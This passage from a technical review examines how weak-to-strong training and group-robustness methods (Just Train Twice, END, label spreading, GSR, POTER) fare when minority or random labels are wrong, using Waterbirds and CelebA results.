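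A comparison with the auxiliary confidence loss from Burns and colleagues, which keeps every example, raises further doubt about how much selection helps. Liu, Dong and Lei tested that loss on Waterbirds with four weights from 0.2 to 0.8. Enhanced-W2S improved worst-group accuracy by more, but its mean relative improvement was only 3.4 percentage points higher with a biased supervisor and 3.9 points higher with a balanced one.

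Subtracting these from the results above gives a worst-group improvement of about 28.7% for the confidence loss with a biased supervisor, compared with 32.2% for Enhanced-W2S. The confidence loss therefore achieved about nine tenths of Enhanced-W2S's gain without discarding any minority images. Both methods reduce the influence of weak labels to which the student assigns low probability, and this may matter more than the mix of groups. Enhanced-W2S had a clearer advantage in average accuracy, where the confidence loss gained only about 1.8%.

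### Group information in the tuning

Liu, Dong and Lei's training procedure uses no group labels, as they say, because it relies only on the student's entropy and the weak labels. Their experiments did use group information in other ways.

They chose $p$ and $q$ by grid search. With a balanced supervisor, they searched five values of $p$ from 0.2 to 1 and three values of $q$, leaving out the combination that amounts to ordinary training on all the data. With a biased supervisor, they allowed only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for $p$, to emphasise the filtering of minority examples. Someone applying the method would therefore need to know whether the supervisor was balanced or biased before choosing the range. They assume that the minority's share of the supervisor's data is usually known and that practitioners can control its share of the unlabelled data they collect. Both assumptions require some knowledge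 of the groups.

The Enhanced-W2S experiments that required validation data used 20% of the balanced test set. On Waterbirds this is about 361 images, a quarter of them from each group. The paper doesn't report whether settings were chosen by average or worst-group accuracy. Either measure would use group information, because minority images make up half of a balanced set and so affect the average far more than they would in a random sample from the skewed data. Tuning also gives Enhanced-W2S an advantage over plain weak-to-strong training, since its result can come from the best of 9 or 14 combinations of settings.

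The validation images presumably had true labels too, although the weak-to-strong setting assumes there are none. Li and Cai's result shows that even a modest number of such labels can be valuable. With frozen features, one could also use the 361 images to refit the student's last layer, as in deep feature reweighting. Liu, Dong and Lei don't compare their method with this option, so it isn't clear that tuning confidence-based selection is the best use of these labels.

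The method might work with fewer labels or a skewed validation set. The gains appeared in nearly all pairs, which suggests they don't depend on one lucky setting. But average accuracy on skewed data would probably be a poor way to choose $p$, as it was for choosing the settings of Just Train Twice.

### Student–supervisor disagreement by group

Neither part of this study measures how well disagreement finds minority examples. The selection step doesn't use the weak label, and the loss depends on disagreement but doesn't flag any examples.

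*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to identify reliable supervision within an ensemble of weak models, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues predict from the supervisor's activations which of its labels are correct. Both methods are designed to find correct labels rather than minority examples, and a correctly labeled example could come from either group.

There is also little evidence from language models. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) used a model with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million, and measured both fairness and task performance. Fairness did not consistently improve from supervisor to student under plain training, or when only the supervisor was trained with a penalty for unfairness. It improved consistently when both models were trained with the penalty. A student can therefore surpass its supervisor on the task without treating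 groups more evenly.

No published study appears to report the precision and recall of student–supervisor disagreement for finding minority-group examples. Such figures exist for several methods that use true labels, including Kumar's blur test. The equivalent for weak-to-strong training would be the share of each group on which the student and supervisor disagree, and how often the student is right.

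Liu, Dong and Lei plot entropy separately for majority and minority images, and again for the four combinations of a correct or incorrect supervisor and student. They could use the data they already have to count those four combinations within each group, which would give both precision and recall and show how many of the supervisor's minority errors the student copied.

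## 2022–2026: when the labels of minority examples are wrong

When a model disagrees with a label, either the shortcut has failed or the label is wrong. A network that relies on the background gives the label "waterbird" a low probability both for a correctly labelled waterbird on land and for a landbird on land that someone has mislabelled as a waterbird. Both images have a high loss, so an error set contains both. Labelling mistakes are common in practice. *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites error rates of up to 40% in hand-labelled image datasets.

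### What label errors do to an ideal flag

Suppose the first model on Waterbirds predicts from the background alone, regardless of label errors, and flags every image whose label differs from its prediction. The table shows the expected results for four sets of labels.

| Labels | Minority images flagged | Majority images flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 240 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
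| 10% wrong at random | 216 | 455 | 32% | 90% |
| 30% wrong at random | 168 | 1,366 | 11% | 70% |
| 60% wrong, minority only | 96 | 0 | 100% | 40% |

Random errors mainly hurt precision. A 10% error rate removes 24 minority images from the flagged set, because their wrong labels now match the background, but it adds 455 majority images. There are 19 times as many majority images as minority ones, so even a low error rate can fill much of the flagged set with majority images.

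Giving the flagged images more weight then does harm. If training repeats each one 100 times, as Just Train Twice does on Waterbirds, the new training set has about 21,600 copies of correctly labelled minority images and 45,550 copies of mislabelled majority images. The label matches the bird in only 36% of this set. A rule that calls every bird on land a waterbird and every bird on water a landbird matches the label in 94%.

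Real networks seem to behave similarly. When Oh and colleagues ran Just Train Twice on Waterbirds with 20% random label errors, its average accuracy was 13.5%. With two classes, a network can only do that badly by systematically choosing the wrong one. On a small synthetic dataset, the method also favoured the minority and ignored the majority. The idealised case exaggerates the damage at lower noise, since average accuracy was still 67.0% with 10% errors.

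### Errors that follow the shortcut

The last row of the table is closer to what a weak supervisor would produce. A supervisor that relies on the background mislabels mainly minority images, and with two classes, each of these wrong labels matches the background. A first model that relies on the same shortcut predicts the same wrong label, so the image is no longer flagged.

An ordinarily trained network can make a large share of its mistakes this way. On CelebA, Oh and colleagues measured such a network's accuracy at 95.2% on average and 48.7% on the worst group. If it supplied the weak labels, it would mislabel about half of that group but fewer than 5% of all examples.

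In the idealised case with 60% minority errors, the 96 images that remain flagged all have correct labels, so giving them more weight still helps. After repeating each one 100 times, the type of bird matches 99% of the labels. However, only about 22 of the 96 are waterbirds on land, few enough for a network to memorise. Real flags are also less accurate: Kumar's blur test had a precision of only 37% even without added label errors. A student that used the core feature would instead flag the 144 minority images with wrong labels.

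### Using uncertainty instead of loss

Oh and colleagues' remedy is to select examples on which a model is uncertain, whatever their labels. They call it entropy-based debiasing, or END:

1. Train a first network with a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels, plus a penalty for confident predictions. Average the predictions of several versions saved during training.
2. Compute the entropy of the averaged prediction for each training example, and select the examples with unusually high entropy.
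3. Add several copies of the selected examples to the training set, and train a second network in the ordinary way.

The loss in the first step is $2-2p_y$, twice the generalized cross-entropy at $q=1$, where $p_y$ is the network's probability for the given label. This loss keeps the network from memorising wrong labels. Memorising them could make mislabelled examples look uncertain. The penalty is there because the network may also be confidently wrong about minority examples, which would leave them out of the selection.

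Oh and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a linear model with many two-valued features. They give each example a score that is high when its features are typical of its true class. Suppose 98% of cows and 5% of camels stand on green pasture. A cow on pasture gets $0.98-0.05=0.93$ from that feature, and a cow in the desert gets $-0.93$. If there are enough features and fewer than half of the labels are wrong, nearly all of the most uncertain examples have low scores for their class. Wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the whole dataset, but they are more common among high-loss examples.

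The score adds up every feature that correlates with the class, so it doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. The theorem therefore shows only that uncertain examples are atypical, not that a particular shortcut fails on them. It also assumes that label errors are random.

The table gives worst-group accuracy at three rates of random label errors.

| | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
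|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 15.1% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

When 30% of the labels are wrong, Just Train Twice does far worse than ordinary training on both datasets, while END loses 1 point on Waterbirds and about 5 on CelebA. Minority examples made up as much as 30% of the set END selected on Waterbirds, up to 6 times their share of the training data. In the idealised case, they make up 11% of the error set at the same noise level.

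END also did well on one problem with naturally occurring errors, which was to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins using laboratory measurements that vary with the conditions. Adding copies of the highest-loss examples raised the worst group's mean squared error from 0.86 to 1.20, while END lowered it to 0.79. END's improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, so the harm from selecting by loss is clearer.

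END doesn't correct any labels. If 60% of minority labels are wrong and the selection ignores labels, about 60% of the selected minority examples have wrong labels, and the second network trains on many copies of them. END uses entropy in the opposite way from Enhanced-W2S, in which Liu, Dong and Lei keep the least uncertain examples and lose most of the minority examples.

### Majority votes among neighbours

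Another approach is to correct the labels before looking for minority examples. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) replaces each label with the most common label among the example's $k$ nearest neighbours in a trained network's feature space. It then refits the last layer with an existing method.

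Their best results came with regularized annotation of domains (RAD), which some of the same researchers had introduced in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024). RAD fits a last layer with a very strong penalty on its weights, so that the layer keeps only a few features, which should mostly be spurious. It flags the examples this layer gets wrong, then fits another last layer with more weight on those examples.

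Neighbour votes work well when errors are random. If 20% of labels are wrong and all the neighbours belong to the same class, a vote among 5 neighbours gives the wrong label about 6% of the time, and a vote among 15 does so only about 0.4% of the time. Consistent with this, Stromberg and colleagues found that noisier labels required more neighbours. The table shows their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, using the version of SELF that selects misclassified examples.

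| Random label errors | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Label spreading, then SELF | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Label spreading, then RAD | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

SELF collapses because it keeps only the examples with the highest loss, and with a good starting network these are mostly mislabelled. Stromberg and colleagues point out that a loss designed for noisy labels wouldn't help. A network that doesn't fit wrong labels still disagrees with them, so the mislabelled examples still enter the error set. These results don't apply directly to SELF's disagreement variants, which rank held-out examples without using their labels.

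These experiments were also easier than the weak-to-strong setting because the base network had trained on correct labels, and only the held-out data used to refit the last layer contained errors. When another team put random errors in the training data from the start, worst-group accuracy at 30% noise was 68.9% instead of 86.9%.

### Reweighting against a clean target set

*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set with correct class and group labels to decide how much weight to give other training examples. The method, group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), trains a network on 90% of the training set and refits its last layer on the other 10%. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights of the examples in that 10% to improve performance on the groups with the highest loss in the small set.

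The adjustment uses an influence function, which estimates how the target loss would change if one training example had slightly more weight:

$$\frac{d R_{\mathrm{target}}}{d w_i}=-\nabla_\theta R_{\mathrm{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$, $\ell_i$ is its loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the fitted layer responds to a small change in that loss. If the result is negative, more weight on the example would lower the target loss, so GSR increases its weight. If the result is positive, GSR decreases the weight, to zero if necessary.

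This can separate examples that the loss alone cannot. For example, a waterbird on land may have the same high loss as a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird". Giving the waterbird more weight makes the last layer rely more on features of the bird, which helps it classify waterbirds on land in the target set. Giving the mislabelled landbird more weight makes the layer worse at recognising landbirds, which raises the loss on other target images.

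With correct labels, GSR averaged 82.5% worst-group accuracy over the four usual benchmarks, compared with 81.5% for deep feature reweighting. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out 10%, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, GSR gave nearly all the mislabelled minority images weights close to zero, and gave most correctly labelled minority images higher weights than majority images.

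The network's features again came from data without added errors, so the test covers only the last layer. Giving an image a weight near zero is also equivalent to dropping it, so if a supervisor mislabels 60% of the minority examples, GSR can use at most the remaining 40%.

### Weights from optimal transport

The broadest comparison so far is in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), which tested several methods with label errors throughout the training set, including errors confined to minority groups. The paper's own method, POTER, also relies on a clean, group-labelled set but doesn't use the loss to choose weights.

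Optimal transport is the problem of reshaping one pile of material into another with the least total movement. In POTER, the first pile is the training set and the second is a reference set, usually made up of minority-group images from the validation data. POTER measures the movement between two images as the squared distance between their features, which come from a network pretrained on ImageNet. It solves a separate problem for each class, so it compares a training image only with reference images that have the same label.

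The solution gives each training image a price, $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would change if the training set contained more of that image. The price is high for images unlike anything in the reference set, and for kinds of image that the training set has in excess. POTER turns prices into weights with

$$w_i\propto\exp(-f_i/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. It rescales the weights so that each class has the same total, caps the largest ones, and trains a single network.

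On Waterbirds with its usual labels, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 6.3 for landbirds on water, compared with 0.3 for landbirds on land. Given the group sizes, this raises the minority groups' share of the total training weight from 5% to about 36%. Weighting images by their distance from the nearest reference images instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.9% to 76.7%. With that rule, any number of similar training images can get a high weight from the same few reference images, whereas optimal transport divides a limited amount of reference material among them.

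Random errors lower worst-group accuracy as follows. Jo and colleagues took END's figures from Oh and colleagues and ran the other methods themselves.

| | Waterbirds, no added errors | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, no added errors | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) | 88.3% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| Label spreading, then RAD | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
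| END | 82.8% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

AFR is the last-layer method that gives an example more weight when the network assigns a lower probability to its given label. With $\gamma=4.4$, mislabelling an image that the network classifies with 99% confidence multiplies its weight by about 75. Group DRO also does badly, even though it uses the group annotation of every training example, because it too puts more weight on high losses. POTER has the highest accuracy on both datasets at 30% noise, but END's accuracy falls less as noise increases and is nearly as high as POTER's on CelebA.

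With 30% label errors on CivilComments, Jo and colleagues measured about 63% each for AFR, label spreading and POTER. Balancing the classes accounts for much of the improvement on this dataset.

### Errors only in the minority

When the errors are confined to minority groups, label spreading can fall much further behind POTER than it does with random errors. The table shows worst-group accuracy as the share of wrong minority labels rises.

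| Minority labels wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, label spreading | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| CelebA, label spreading | 79.4% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

When 60% of minority examples have wrong labels, only 3% of all Waterbirds labels are wrong (144 of 4,795), yet label spreading does far worse than when 30% of all labels are wrong at random. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger to minority groups.

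This happens because adding neighbours makes a vote less accurate when most of their labels are wrong. If an image's neighbours all come from a group with 60% wrong labels, a vote among 5 neighbours is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote among 15 is wrong 79% of the time. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) had warned that methods for handling noisy labels can fail in this way on rare examples, when most of their few labels are misleading.

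POTER's stability may be partly due to the direction of the errors. A waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" is compared with the reference landbirds, which are on water. It differs from them in both bird and background, so it should get a low weight. A mislabelled majority image is harder to reject, because a landbird on land labelled "waterbird" is compared with waterbirds on land, which share its background. Jo and colleagues didn't measure the weights of these two kinds of error separately, so this explanation is untested.

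The POTER experiments also used a different reference set for each kind of noise. The set contained only minority images when the errors were limited to minority examples, and equal numbers of minority and majority images within each class when the errors were random. Someone applying POTER to weak labels would have to choose between these sets, which requires some idea of what mistakes the supervisor makes.

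### How much the clean validation data contribute

POTER needs validation data with correct class labels and group annotations, both to build the reference set and to choose its settings by worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the reference set for minority-only errors has 599 minority images, while the training set has 240. Deep feature reweighting would refit the last layer directly on such images, but Jo and colleagues' noise experiments don't include it, so they don't show whether the clean data is better used to compute weights or to refit the last layer.

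POTER tolerates a smaller or worse reference set, at least when the training labels have no added errors. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.8% with about 60 reference images. It was 82.5% when 30% of the reference labels were flipped, which meant that about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" were landbirds. It was 89.3% without any group annotations, using the whole validation set as the reference and tuning by average accuracy. But half of the Waterbirds validation set comes from minority groups, so its composition still supplies group information. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from the validation data.

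Errors in the group annotations can matter as much as errors in the class labels. Stromberg and colleagues analysed this in the paper that introduced RAD. Suppose there are two equal classes, the minority makes up 5% of the data, and 10% of the annotations of the spurious feature are wrong. Most of the examples annotated as minority then belong to the majority. By their formula, sampling equally from the annotated groups produces a set that is only about 16% minority, instead of 50%. Wrong class labels cause a similar problem for flagging, because the majority is so much larger that its mislabelled examples outnumber the minority examples among those flagged.

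### Whether mislabelled examples have less steady losses

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that minority examples have a consistently high loss during training because they are scarce, while the loss of mislabelled examples is erratic. If so, a method that selects high-loss examples throughout training would pick minority examples more reliably than mislabelled ones, and the case against loss-based selection may be too pessimistic.

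Their method, CreDRO, trains several networks, each on a different share of the highest-loss examples in every batch, from half of the batch to all of it. The networks' disagreement measures how uncertain they are. To test the effect of label errors, the researchers added random errors to 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. CreDRO was better at detecting which images came from other datasets than a version that selected its training examples at random.

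This result doesn't establish the claim about losses. The test had no minority groups, and it measured how well the method detected unfamiliar images, not which examples it selected. Every network trained on at least half of each batch, so the selected examples could include all the mislabelled images. With 20% of labels wrong, mislabelled images would make up at most about 40% of the selected examples on average, so CreDRO might still work even if those images always had the highest losses.

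The collapse of Just Train Twice and SELF doesn't refute the claim either, because both select examples from losses at a single point in training. A direct test would record each example's loss over many epochs and compare correctly labelled minority examples with mislabelled majority ones. But the distinction wouldn't help much if the supervisor follows the shortcut, because a student that learns the same shortcut will fit the supervisor's wrong labels quickly and their loss will stay low.

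### How closely injected errors resemble a weak supervisor's

Random errors are a poor substitute for a weak supervisor's mistakes because they fall mostly on majority examples and can't be predicted from the image. Burns and colleagues found that students average out random errors but copy systematic ones. The main evidence for END and label spreading is that they work under random noise, which doesn't show that they can handle weak labels.

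Label errors confined to the minority groups are more like a weak supervisor's errors, because they occur in the groups where such a supervisor tends to fail and the wrong label matches the background. The tested error rates of 10% to 60% are also realistic. Kumar's ordinarily trained network misclassified about 43% of waterbirds on land and 22% of landbirds on water. A supervisor with the same error rates would mislabel about 65 of the 240 minority images in the training set.

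But Jo and colleagues chose at random which minority images to mislabel. A real supervisor would probably mislabel particular kinds of image, such as small birds against large, clear backgrounds. Its errors would then cluster, making neighbour votes less reliable, and a student could learn when to repeat the errors. A supervisor also mislabels some majority images, so both patterns in the idealised Waterbirds case can occur at once, lowering both precision and recall.

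None of the tests of END, label spreading, GSR, POTER and CreDRO used labels from a weaker model. The supervisors that Liu, Dong and Lei trained on skewed data would provide such labels for Waterbirds, where the true labels and groups are known. Running the five methods on those labels would show whether the results for injected errors also hold for a weaker model's errors.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* recommends collecting several labels for each rare example instead of dropping it. This helps only if the labellers make different mistakes, and supervisors that share a shortcut would make the same ones.
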